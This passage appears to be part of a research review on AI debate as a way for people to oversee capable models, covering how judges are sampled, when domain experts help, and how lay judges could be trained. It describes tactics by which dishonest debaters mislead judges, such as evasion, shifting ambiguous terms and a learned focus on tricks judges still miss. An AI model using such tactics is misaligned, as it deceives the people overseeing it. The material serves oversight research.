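Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, deal with arguments that do rest on human judgment. Suppose Alice claims that most published papers support a statistical assumption, and says that two thirds of them do. If her claim is false, at most half really do, so at least a sixth of all the papers are ones she has described wrongly. When Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, his chance of hitting a false one is at least

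$$\frac{1/6}{2/3}=\frac14.$$

If Alice says instead that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single error would overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to look for one. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Bob wins if he shows that her argument is this fragile. Alice therefore has to use arguments that can survive a few mistakes, which is sensible when people judge each piece.

Bob's chosen paper may itself need breaking down, so the debate can continue for several levels, and a person judges only the claim at the end. If Bob has a one in four chance of choosing correctly at each level, his chance of reaching a false claim three levels down is 1 in 64, and catching Alice with 95% probability takes about 190 repetitions. If a person judged the end of every repetition, one question would need 190 judgments, though that is far fewer than the 970,299 claims in a tree with 99 branches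 at each of three levels. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it uses only people's verdicts, with no information about how they reach them. Their judge is also idealised and always answers correctly.

#### Letting the debaters settle it

AI systems could also try to resolve their disagreement before anyone judges it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 620 expert-level questions where two models had given different answers and one was right. For up to five turns, the models looked for the crux of their disagreement, and each could switch to the other's answer. The judges, all weaker AI models, then chose the right answer 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

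The judges barely affected this result. The models agreed on an answer in about 98% of cases, and a judge that Jiang and colleagues examined closely accepted the agreed answer nearly every time. Always trusting the better model of each pair would have scored 64.6%. In one of the two pairs, stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

If people judged only the disagreements that remained, they would see about 1 question in 50. However, more than a third of the answers the models agreed on were wrong, and no person would ever see those errors. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are honestly looking for the truth, which debate is supposed to avoid assuming. Their method may help honest models correct each other, but it can't replace human judges in catching dishonest ones.

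#### Judging a sample

The most practical way to save time and money is still the one in the original 2018 proposal, in which people judge some of the debates and a model learns to predict their verdicts on the rest. Judging 1% of a million debates would take people about 1,800 hours. The 65 judges who passed both screening tests could do that in three weeks at ten hours a week each, for about $33,000. Even at $86 an hour, it would cost only about $158,000.

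Nobody knows whether having humans judge 1% of the debates would be enough, and the share probably has to grow as the debaters find new ways to argue. The predictor would also repeat the judges' systematic errors across the other 990,000 debates, so a developer who relies on it should spend much of the money saved on choosing the judges well.

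## When to use domain experts as judges

A developer can also recruit judges who know the subject, such as doctors for debates about medicine. Suppose two debaters dispute whether a patient with kidney disease can safely take ibuprofen. A doctor may already know that ibuprofen can damage weak kidneys, and may notice that a reassuring trial cited by one debater excluded people with kidney disease, which most lay judges wouldn't think to check. A doctor may also be harder to sway with something irrelevant, such as a moving account of the patient's back pain.

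Knowing the facts, spotting bad arguments and resisting bias are separate advantages, and an expert can have one without the others. No study seems to have compared experts' and lay judges' verdicts on the same AI debates. Carro and colleagues, for instance, recruited only non-experts, because debate is meant for questions outside the judge's field. The evidence on experts therefore comes from professionals doing related work, such as deciding legal cases or grading AI answers.

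### Knowing the facts

A judge's knowledge of the subject helps most when debaters can make claims that nobody else checks, as they could in Khan and colleagues' trial without verified quotations. In a medical debate, a doctor can check some of these claims, since an invented claim about kidneys may contradict something the doctor knows.

But this advantage shrinks as models learn more. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a chatbot answered difficult questions better than people or the chatbot did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked to the chatbot for more than one turn were less likely to be right. They suggest that some participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's.

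A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answer on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without any skill at judging. Suppose the person knows 30% of the answers on a four-choice test, and the model is right 60% of the time on every kind of question. The person alone scores about 48% by guessing on the rest, the model alone scores 60%, and the two together score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same person raises its score by only 1.5 points.

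An expert knows more than 30% of the answers in their own field, so the advantage lasts longer, but it shrinks in the same way. Facts are also the easiest part of expertise to give a lay judge, because an expert can write them down.

### Spotting bad arguments

Some errors are obvious only to people who work in the field. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. One problem concerned a four-dimensional spacetime and closely resembled a published calculation in five dimensions. Two of the weaker agents found the published calculation and used its formulas without adapting them. Chandra and colleagues cite this as an example of a mistake that an expert might find obvious. A lay judge would have seen formulas that matched a real paper, and software that checks quotations would have approved them.

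Experts notice similar errors in other subjects. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten domain experts reviewed AI answers to scholarly questions without being told what to look for. All ten found incorrect answers. Several found answers that got basic scientific principles wrong or confused two technical concepts. Five worried that plausible-sounding statements would mislead non-experts, though this is their opinion rather than the result of a test on non-experts.

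Experts can also be wrong about what good reasoning looks like. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians read two written diagnoses for each of 31 difficult cases, one by an AI system called CaBot and one by the human expert who had discussed the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physicians identified the source correctly only 26% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The 95% interval runs from 17% to 38%, so the result is unlikely to be bad luck. One physician thought CaBot's text had "human speech patterns" and the human's had "AI speech patterns".

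The physicians also rated CaBot's diagnoses higher for overall quality, justification, citations and how well they engaged the reader. The ratings may have been deserved, and the physicians weren't asked to catch a deliberately misleading diagnosis. But the result shows that a model can already write in a way specialists admire, and a debater with the wrong answer could use the same style.

### Resisting bias inside and outside the field

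The best evidence that professionals resist bias comes from law. In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) asked judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public to apply two ambiguous laws. In one problem, a group had left reusable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve, and participants decided whether this broke a law against dumping debris. Some read that the water was for immigrants, and others that it was for construction workers. This difference should not have affected their answers, because the law and the containers were the same.

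Among members of the public who favoured hierarchy and individualism, 77% found a violation when the water was for immigrants and 41% when it was for construction workers. Among those who favoured equality and community, the figures were 52% and 74%. In the other problem, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre that was either for or against abortion. The table shows how much more likely people were, across both problems, to find a violation when that verdict suited their cultural outlook.

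| Group | People | Shift toward the verdict that suited them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 800 | 22 (± 6) |
| Law students | 284 | 12 (± 14) |
| Lawyers | 217 | 2 (± 14) |
| Judges | 253 | −5 (± 12) |

Judges' verdicts showed no sign of following their outlook, and the 27-point gap between them and the public is far too large to be chance. But the study can't rule out a small bias. The judges' results were 20 times as likely if outlook had no effect on their verdicts as if it shifted them by 10 points, but only 2.7 times as likely as if it shifted them by 5 points. The estimate for lawyers is similarly rough.

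The resistance was also limited to legal problems. When Kahan and colleagues asked the same judges about the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana, they split along cultural lines like everyone else. Lawyers did about as well as judges on the legal problems, so the resistance seems to come more from legal training than from practice at being neutral. A retired judge may therefore be a good choice for a debate about a statute, but has no known advantage in a debate about vaccines.

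The experiment has two other limitations for a developer. Kahan and colleagues compared different people instead of following the same people through their careers, so those who become judges may have been less biased to begin with. The experiment also measured bias rather than accuracy, because the laws were deliberately ambiguous. Most judges reached the same conclusion whatever their outlook, but nobody can show that the conclusion was correct.

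#### Professional judges still make intuitive errors

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), in *Blinking on the Bench*, gave trial judges in Florida a three-question test in which each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind immediately. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The 252 judges who finished the test averaged 1.23 correct answers out of 3, between the averages for students at the University of Michigan (1.18) and Harvard (1.43). Years of experience on the bench made almost no difference to their scores.

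On the bat and ball question, 69% of the judges gave the wrong answer, 10 cents. On average, these judges estimated that 91% of their colleagues would get the question right, while those who had answered correctly estimated 65%. The judges who got it wrong seem to have found the question easier, which is another reason not to choose judges by their confidence.

Judges made errors on a task from their own job similar to those they made on puzzles at a conference. Guthrie and colleagues described a schoolteacher who had lost his right arm in a road accident and asked 75 judges how much compensation they would award. Half of them read that his lawyer had demanded $10 million during failed settlement talks, a figure they were supposed to ignore. Those judges awarded $2.21 million on average, compared with $808,000 among judges who hadn't seen the demand. In another version, a hopeless request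 to dismiss the case mentioned a legal minimum of $75,000, and average awards fell by nearly 30%.

So judges resisted political bias within their field, but an irrelevant number still swayed them. This may be because lawyers can use a statute to determine which facts count, but have no rule for setting the dollar value of a lost arm. If so, an expert's resistance to bias depends both on whether the question belongs to their field and on whether the field has an established method for answering it.

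This explanation also fits the warning about expert forecasters that *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (by Irving and Askell) bases on Philip Tetlock's research. Political experts know many more facts about a country than amateurs do, but they have no agreed method for turning those facts into the probability of a coup. However, forecasters have no opponent to point out what they missed, so political experts might do better judging a debate than forecasting alone.

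None of this work tested experts on the styles that swayed Liu and colleagues' judges. Those judges' self-reported familiarity with detective stories didn't help them. A specialist might see through empty jargon from their own field, but the damages experiment gives less reason to expect them to resist anchoring.

### How often experts disagree

If experts reliably recognised good answers, they would agree on which answers are good. The largest dataset on this comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models answer medical questions. In it, physicians decided whether an AI's answer met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Most cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

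If every criterion had a right answer, one physician was wrong whenever two disagreed, so the physicians were wrong at least 11% of the time on average. They may have been wrong more often, because two graders can agree on the same wrong answer. Physicians said that the criterion was met in 77% of decisions, and two people who answered at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. Medical training removed only a little more than a third of that disagreement.

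Borgohain and Mariathas report that HealthBench found 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, presumably on a different measure. Agreement between physicians and an AI grader fell in the same range.

Replacing a few unusual graders would have done little to reduce disagreement among the physicians. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. Most of the rest was specific to the case. These results don't show that the physicians were equally accurate, because two graders can be equally strict and make mistakes on different cases.

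The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or contained an ambiguous phrase, but hardly changed when the medical evidence itself was unsettled. This is mildly encouraging for debate, because a debater can supply the missing detail and an opponent can point out the ambiguity. Even so, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

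Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more when they graded cases in their own specialty. But the data didn't include the physicians' specialties, so the researchers had to guess them from the cases each physician had graded. Their test could easily have missed a real effect.

Experts disagree most about borderline cases. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists agreed on 75% of samples overall but only 48% of those with borderline abnormalities. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, had two separate groups of physicians grade the answers that 23 model runs gave to the same 250 cases. The groups mostly agreed, and their largest disagreements often involved answers that were broadly plausible but omitted something important, such as when the patient should go to an emergency department.

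Debates may produce many such cases, because two copies of the same model are equally skilled and each argues to make its answer look plausible. Disagreement among experts who judge debates could therefore exceed 22.5%, unless the debaters' objections to each other make the better answer clear.

### When the AI knows more than the expert

GPT-6 Astra, the best agent in Chandra and colleagues' physics test, solved 49 of the 50 problems. At first, it seemed to have failed several more, but when the researchers went back to the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. After the physicists corrected the errors, Astra's answers to those problems were all right.

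The physicists had almost ideal conditions for getting the answers right. They chose the problems themselves, often adapting a calculation from one of their recent papers, and a typical problem would take such an expert up to a day to solve. A debate judge usually has a few minutes and doesn't choose the question.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found faulty questions on a larger scale. Faculty members and graduate researchers examined 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written benchmark, on which an automatic grader had marked every attempt by the model GPT-5.6-Sol wrong. In 86 cases, the question or its official answer was faulty. The model was wrong in only 8, and the grader had rejected a correct answer in the other 4. Removing the faulty questions raised the model's score from 47% to 79%.

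Many of the 86 questions were ambiguous or lacked an assumption, so the official answer wasn't always wrong. The reviewers could also see the model's response, and a fluent derivation may have persuaded some of them. They examined only questions that the model had apparently failed, so their corrections could hardly lower its score. Still, at least 86 of the 202 questions in the set were unusable, which is too many to treat an expert's answer as the truth without checking it.

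#### Who is right when they disagree?

As models improve, an expert who disagrees with one is more and more likely to be the one who is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the expert is right with probability $e$, the AI is right with probability $a$, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the probability that the expert is right is

$$\frac{e(1-a)}{e(1-a)+a(1-e)}.$$

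The table uses an expert who is right 90% of the time.

| AI's accuracy | How often they disagree | Chance that the expert is right when they do |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 79% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 98% | 12% | 16% |

The expert is equally good in every row. With the weakest AI, a developer who always sided with the expert would correct about four errors for each one they introduced. With the strongest AI, they would introduce about five errors for each one they corrected. Ansari and colleagues' result looks much like the bottom row, since most of the apparent model failures were not the model's fault.

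Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments that found a similar pattern when people and AI systems worked together. If the people were better at the task than the AI, the combination usually did better than either alone. If the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

#### Judging an argument is easier than finding it

An expert may recognise a better answer than the one they would have given. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with five AI systems on 150 primary care cases. The physicians' plans for tests scored 67 out of 100, while the AI systems' plans scored from 72 to 90. Reviewers rated 20.7% of the physicians' work poor or very poor, compared with 4.7% to 14.0% for the AI systems. But these scores measure what physicians produce alone, not how well they judge answers. A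 physician who forgot to order a blood test may agree that the patient needs it once a debater explains why.

Similarly, the physicists in Chandra and colleagues' test went back to their calculations once they knew that another answer existed, and found their own mistakes. Debate is supposed to work this way on a judge who starts out wrong, and here it happened with a model that could match or beat the physicists. However, their problems had definite answers, they had time to redo the calculations, and no second AI defended their errors.

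Expert judges are therefore still useful when the AI is very capable, but what they should decide changes. An expert's opinion about the final answer loses value as the AI improves, but their ability to check whether one step follows from another may stay useful for longer if the debaters can break the argument into steps that a person can check.

### The missing comparison between experts and lay judges

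A direct experiment would have three groups judge the same debates: experts in the field, experts in another demanding field, and lay judges. The second group would show whether any advantage the field's experts have over lay judges comes from knowing the subject or from being highly educated professionals.

Asking each judge for a probability before and after the debate would help separate the three parts of expertise. If experts in the field are ahead before the debate and gain nothing more from it, their advantage is knowledge of the facts. If the debate also moves their odds further toward the right answer than other judges' odds, they are better at weighing the arguments. The researchers could repeat Liu and colleagues' style test with all three groups to measure resistance to bias.

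Choosing the questions would be the hard part, because experts who already know the answers will score well without reading the debate. The researchers need questions that specialists often get wrong on their own but whose answers are known for certain, such as new calculations that a computer has verified. With about 260 verdicts per group, the judges would cost roughly $9,000 at the rates for short debates given earlier, a small sum for a developer deciding whether to spend millions on experts.

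### What experts can do besides giving verdicts

#### Writing test questions

A test question written by an expert can be used to measure hundreds of judges, whereas a verdict settles only one debate. Chandra and colleagues' contributors wrote questions using a method that would suit many technical fields. They took a problem from one of their recent papers and changed some parameters, so that nobody could look up or guess the new answer. The contributor could reuse existing work to solve the new version, but anyone else had to understand the original calculation first.

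A test of debate also needs a plausible wrong answer, and the experts' own mistakes are a good source. An error that a specialist made and later corrected is likely to fool other people too. Before using a question, the tester should have a second expert solve it without seeing the first solution, and check any question where a strong model disagrees with both experts.

Developers also still need experts to decide which questions matter. When Chandra and colleagues asked AI agents to suggest new problems, the agents concentrated on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. If models write their own test questions, they might produce thousands from which a developer learns little about the important debates.

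#### Supplying facts that judges can check

Experts can write a short reference sheet for each topic, with definitions, accepted figures and common mistakes. For the ibuprofen debate, they could explain how the drug affects the kidneys and warn judges to check which patients a trial included. The sheet gives lay judges some of the experts' knowledge and a little of their skill at spotting bad arguments.

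One mistake on the sheet can mislead every judge who reads it, so at least two experts should check each sheet. Debaters should also be free to challenge any entry, and an expert can then review that entry instead of judging the whole debate.

#### Auditing a sample

Ansari and colleagues offer a good model for an audit. They matched each question to an auditor who worked in its subfield. The auditor first checked whether the question was clear and the official answer correct, and only then whether the model had made a mistake. In an audit of debates, this order would stop the auditor from blaming a judge for a faulty question.

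Even a large team may not have experts in every subject. Ansari and colleagues audited only 56 of the 70 problems in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, because they lacked the people and expertise for the rest.

When experts audit verdicts, they should include some that nobody has disputed, because otherwise they will miss the errors that everyone agreed on. Suppose lay judges have given 10,000 verdicts and experts spend an hour each on 300 chosen at random. If 10% of the verdicts are wrong, the audit's estimate of the error rate will usually fall between 7% and 13%. The audit takes 300 hours of expert time instead of 10,000, and an hour per verdict is long enough to redo a calculation.

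### Choosing a role for the experts

1. Before any debate, ask at least two experts to answer a sample of the questions separately. If they agree and can prove their answers, the developer doesn't need debate for those questions. Use them to test judges.
2. If the experts disagree, find out why. If the question is ambiguous or lacks information, rewrite it and ask again. If they disagree about values, expertise can't settle the matter, and the choice of judges needs the same care as for any other question of values.
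3. Check whether the field has an established way to decide whether a single step is right, as in a proof, a dose calculation or the wording of a statute. If it doesn't, as in most political forecasting, don't assume that experts will judge better than lay people. Choose judges by their scores on test debates, and let experts apply on the same terms as everyone else.
4. If the field does have such a method, see whether lay judges can follow the arguments with a reference sheet. Give both groups the same test debates. If lay judges do about as well, let them give the verdicts, and have the experts write the sheets and audit a sample.
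5. If experts do clearly better, have them give the verdicts on debates that turn on a technical step. Match them by subfield, because a specialist in one branch of physics may not even know the terms used in another. How many experts should judge each debate depends on how their verdicts are combined.
6. Compare the experts' unaided answers with the AI's on recent questions whose answers are certain. Once the AI is more accurate, ask experts to rule on the disputed step instead of the final answer, and don't let them overrule the AI only because they would have answered differently.
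7. Repeat the comparison with each new model. If experts can no longer tell valid steps from invalid ones in the test debates, stop using their verdicts on that kind of question, because auditors from the same field would probably miss the same errors.

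## How to train judges, and what training achieves

Experts are expensive and don't always judge well, so a developer may prefer to train the lay judges it can easily hire. Even a small improvement would be valuable. If judges' errors are random and independent, raising their accuracy from 70% to 75% helps about as much as collecting 75% more verdicts. The best evidence that a short course could raise accuracy comes from people who predict world events, a different task from judging debates.

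### What researchers have been asked to find out

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell put seven questions to social scientists:

1. How well do people judge debates without any training?
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones?
3. Does judging skill carry over from one subject to another?
4. Can training make people better judges?
5. Which kinds of question do people answer well?
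6. Which rules make a debate easier to judge?
7. Do people judge better together than alone?

For the fourth question, they suggested testing six methods: practice, debiasing (teaching people to counteract their cognitive biases), argument mapping (diagramming an argument's claims and the reasons for them), peer review (having judges check each other's reasoning), tournaments and expert panels. They proposed using people as the debaters because the AI systems of 2019 couldn't hold a debate in ordinary language. Current models can, so researchers can now test training methods with the kind of debater that judges will face.

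In August 2025, UK AISI returned to the subject with a list of research problems for The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million. Eight concern systematic errors by human raters. They cover weighting raters' answers by confidence, letting raters discuss a case, and giving them AI assistants. None is about whether training makes raters more accurate. The closest is about whether people can learn how long to spend on each judgment, since very easy and very hard choices are best made quickly. For example, a judge who still can't follow a debate about quantum computing after ten minutes might do better to answer 50% and move on.

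In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI: biased judgment, contested values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to check the work. Training could plausibly reduce bias and improve reasoning. It can't settle disputes about values, and judges would have to train as doctors to learn enough medicine to check a diagnosis. Psychologists have studied biased judgment for decades, but Voudouris and colleagues note that researchers have rarely applied this work to people evaluating open-ended text.

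### What 45 minutes of training did for forecasters

The Good Judgment Project tested training in a randomised experiment. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. In the first year, they randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to probability training, scenario training or no training. Some volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but could see others' predictions, and some worked in teams.

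Both courses took about 45 minutes. The probability course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. It included questions to check their understanding. The scenario course taught them to imagine more possible futures and map them as decision trees. The volunteers then spent months predicting events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

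The table shows average Brier scores for people who worked alone on questions that stayed open for at least a month. These scores run from 0 (best) to 2, while those for debate judges run from 0 to 1.

| Year and training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, none | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 2, none | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
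| Year 2, probability | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Probability training lowered these scores by 6% to 10%. It also worked better than scenario training in the first year, so the content of a course matters. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found improvements of 6% to 11% over four yearly tournaments, again from less than an hour of training.

Training still helped after Mellers and colleagues accounted for the possibility that trained people did better only because they forecast later, when more was known, or updated more often. In the second year, training helped people working alone more than people in teams, so it may add less for judges who will discuss their verdicts.

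#### What would this mean for a judge's accuracy?

Suppose a judge is right with probability $p$ and always gives the favoured answer that same probability. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, the judge's Brier score is

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p).$$

A judge who is right 70% of the time has a score of 0.21. Lowering that by 6% to 11% gives 0.197 to 0.187, the scores of judges who are right 73% and 75% of the time. So if training helped judges as much as it helped forecasters, a reasonable guess is that their accuracy would rise by three to five percentage points.

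But a better Brier score can come from better calibration alone. A judge who always says 90% but is right 70% of the time scores 0.25. If a course teaches this judge to say 70% instead, the score improves by 16% even though the verdicts stay the same. Mellers and colleagues found that training also improved forecasters' resolution, which is how well their probabilities distinguish events that happen from events that don't, so calibration wasn't the whole benefit. Still, anyone testing a course for judges should report accuracy as well as Brier scores.

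#### Did the effect last, and did it transfer?

The forecasting tournaments show that training helps over a season of several months, but they don't show that people never need to repeat it. Collins explains in *Better forecasting* that forecasters could reread the course material throughout the year, and that the project offered training in each of its first four years. The tournaments therefore support a slightly weaker claim than Irving and Askell make when they cite this research as evidence that a brief course still helps one or two years later.

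The benefit of the course carried over to new questions, since people took it before they saw most of the questions they had to answer. But all the questions were forecasts about politics and economics. Forecasters also read news that nobody wrote to deceive them personally, whereas a judge reads arguments by two debaters who are both trying to win.

Parts of the course would also be less useful to a judge. Knowing how often governments fall helps to predict whether one will, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a proof is valid. The advice on overconfidence and weighing new evidence is more relevant. Researchers don't know which parts produced the improvement, so a developer who shortens the course for judges may cut the part that worked. Chang and colleagues recommend that future work identify the effective parts.

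The volunteers were also unusual in that all had at least a bachelor's degree, nearly two thirds had some postgraduate education, and they had completed about two hours of tests to take part. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that people who deliberated longer and updated their beliefs more often were more accurate. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a course may do little for crowdworkers who hurry through the debates afterwards.

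### Why a lecture on biases isn't enough

Debiasing training may work unusually well for forecasting. Collins considers forecasting a rare exception and describes the evidence for such training in general as limited. Chang and colleagues reviewed earlier research and divided debiasing methods into four types, which had quite different results. The middle column of the table gives a way each type could work for a debate judge.

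| Method | What a judge would do | Results in other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Attend a lesson on anchoring and confirmation bias | Least effective, with mixed results at best for confirmation bias |
| Procedure | Before the verdict, write down the best reason the other side could be right | Learning how to avoid an error works better than only hearing about it |
| Feedback | See the right answer after each verdict | Better calibration and resolution |
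| Presentation | Read "10 of 1,000 patients" instead of "1%" | More accurate and more consistent answers |

The weak results for explanation agree with Liu and colleagues' finding that judges in their debates who already knew about a bias followed it as often as anyone else. A judge can know what anchoring is and still not notice it in a particular speech. A written procedure works even if the judge doesn't notice the bias, because the judge follows the procedure every time.

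Many of the earlier studies tested students in a single session, often after only 10 to 15 minutes of training. Such studies can show that a method works right after training, but not that it still works after three months of judging.

Argument mapping would be easy to add to a course. In the debate about ibuprofen and kidney disease, the judge could write "the drug is safe for this patient" at the top, put the reassuring trial beneath it, and draw a line from the trial to the objection that it excluded people with kidney disease. The map would then show whether anyone had answered the objection. This might help judges who overlook clear arguments, but the main experiments with human judges have included neither mapping nor peer review.

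#### Practice material for known biases

Practice usually requires questions with known answers, but Irving and Askell describe an experiment that suggests how judges could practice without them. Researchers sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers and randomly varied whether the name sounded white or African American. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called back, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't matter. A trainer could have judges decide debates about whether to interview an applicant, give half the judges a white-sounding name and half an African American-sounding one, and then show them how the two groups' verdicts differed.

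Irving and Askell also mention a set of simple gambles that reproduces 14 known biases. A computer can generate new examples from it, which would give judges unlimited practice with known answers. But many of the gambles can be solved with a short calculation, so the honest debater could prove the answer in one speech, and judges would learn little about handling a real dispute.

### What OpenAI learned from debates between people

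In 2019, OpenAI tried to improve the judges in its debate experiments. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes six months of experiments in which one person argued honestly for the right answer and another argued for a worse one. The researchers first planned to show finished debates to crowdworkers, but worried that even carefully screened workers rushed through the task. They then used very capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters. Even when these judges spent about an hour on a debate, they didn't reliably find the right answer, and OpenAI ended up changing the rules of the debates.

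These early debates show that intelligence, effort and time weren't enough under those rules. They don't show that training fails, because the judges had no special training and the team gives no accuracy figures. The team aimed for more than 90% correct verdicts, with at most 10 minutes per debate, and decided to get there by improving the rules.

#### How the dishonest side won

Many of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but confusing problems. In one, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because the cube already displaces its own weight in water.

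In the free-form debates, dishonest debaters avoided questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject by asking new ones. They also used ambiguous words. In a debate about a similar iceberg, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but an increase guarantees a spill only if it means the ice and the air together. The debater could use whichever meaning the opponent wasn't attacking.

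A judge could learn to watch for this trick. But the honest debater also uses ambiguous words, because nobody can define everything in a few hundred characters, so judges can't simply rule against whoever is unclear.

#### New rules and new instructions

Under the new rules, each debater supports a claim with two to four shorter claims, and the opponent objects to specific ones. The next round covers a single disputed objection, and the debate keeps narrowing this way until nobody contests an objection or it reaches its limit. The judge decides mainly on the last, narrow disagreement.

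Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination to deal with ambiguity. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which hasn't seen the arguments made since. In the iceberg debate, the honest side could ask whether "the iceberg" included the air. If the copy answers no, the honest side attacks the conclusion that the water spills over. If it answers yes, the honest side attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If several copies give different answers, the honest side shows the judge the contradiction. The judge spends no time on the questioning unless a debater quotes from it.

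Researchers can save a copy of an AI system but not of a person, so the team designed substitutes for the copy when the debaters are human, such as teams of two in which one partner leaves the room. Cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but UK AISI points out that more recent human experiments, such as the one by Michael and colleagues, haven't used it. UK AISI lists repeating the test as an open problem.

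Judges also received instructions that a course could teach. They were to assume that one debater was completely honest, accept anything both sides agreed on, and decide against a debater they caught lying or misleading them. Looking for one lie is easier than weighing two whole arguments. But if both debaters are dishonest, the judge would accept a falsehood that suited them both. Barnes and colleagues reply that honesty is still the best strategy as long as it usually beats dishonesty, but they hadn't worked out how the assumption would affect the training of AI systems.

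#### An error no judge could catch

Some arguments are so long or confusing that even the honest debater can't find the mistake. Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. The honest side had good reason to think the distances were equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that water squirts farther from one pipe. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where the mistake was.

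A judge who follows the instruction to treat unanswered arguments as correct would get this debate wrong, even with better training. Before paying for a course, a developer should therefore read some of the wrong verdicts and check whether the honest side had given the judge what they needed to decide correctly.

### A course for debate judges

The following course combines the best-supported methods. It takes about five hours, including an hour of lessons and 20 practice debates of 11 minutes each. Paying lay judges $18 an hour would cost about $84 per judge.

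1. **Explain the job.** Tell judges how the debate works, that both sides are trying to win, and what they may assume. OpenAI used such instructions but didn't report a comparison with judges who had none. Untested in AI debate.
2. **Teach judges to weigh evidence.** Adapt the forecasters' lesson on probability, and show with examples how far a strong or weak argument should move a judge's odds. Tested in forecasting, untested in AI debate.
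3. **Practise on debates with known answers.** Use several subjects, and give each side the right answer equally often. The COVID-19 study's debate judges had some practice, but its effect is unknown. Untested in AI debate as a way to raise accuracy.
4. **Score the probabilities.** Ask for a probability before and after each debate and score it with a strictly proper rule. Michael and colleagues used such a rule but didn't compare it with unscored verdicts. Untested in AI debate as a form of training.
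5. **Give feedback immediately.** After each verdict, show the right answer, the score and the passage that should have settled the matter. Then have the judge explain in one sentence what they missed. Feedback has improved probability judgments in other tasks. Untested in AI debate.
6. **Forbid early endings.** Require another round if the judge wants to stop after the first one or has just changed their mind, as Michael and colleagues suggest. Judges of finished debates should read to the end before giving a probability. Untested in AI debate.
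7. **Set an exam.** Use new debates, including some with tricks and subjects that the course didn't cover. Researchers have tested judges in this way, but not to measure what a course taught them.

Twenty debates are enough to reveal serious overconfidence. If a judge says 90% every time and really is right 90% of the time, the chance of getting 14 or fewer of the 20 right is about 1%. Detecting slight overconfidence takes many more debates. Showing that a judge who says 90% is really right 85% of the time would take about 200 verdicts, or 37 hours at 11 minutes each.

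Judges can practise calibration in less time by answering quick factual questions than by judging debates. Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes a calibration game that the organisation developed for its staff and then released to the public. At 15 seconds each, 200 questions would take 50 minutes. It's unclear whether someone who learns to be less sure about facts such as the length of the Nile will also be less sure about a persuasive debater, so the exam should still measure calibration on debates.

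### What happens when the debaters adapt

A course can teach judges to resist known tricks, but the debaters keep learning too. Suppose dishonest debaters have five tricks, and untrained judges fall for each of them half the time. After the course, judges fall for four of the tricks only 10% of the time but still fall for the fifth half the time. In an exam that uses all five equally, the tricks now work in

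$$\frac{4\times10\%+50\%}{5}=18\%$$

of debates, down from 50%. But a debater that learns from the verdicts will soon use only the fifth trick, and its success rate will be 50% again. The judges haven't forgotten anything, but the exam result no longer describes the debates they see.

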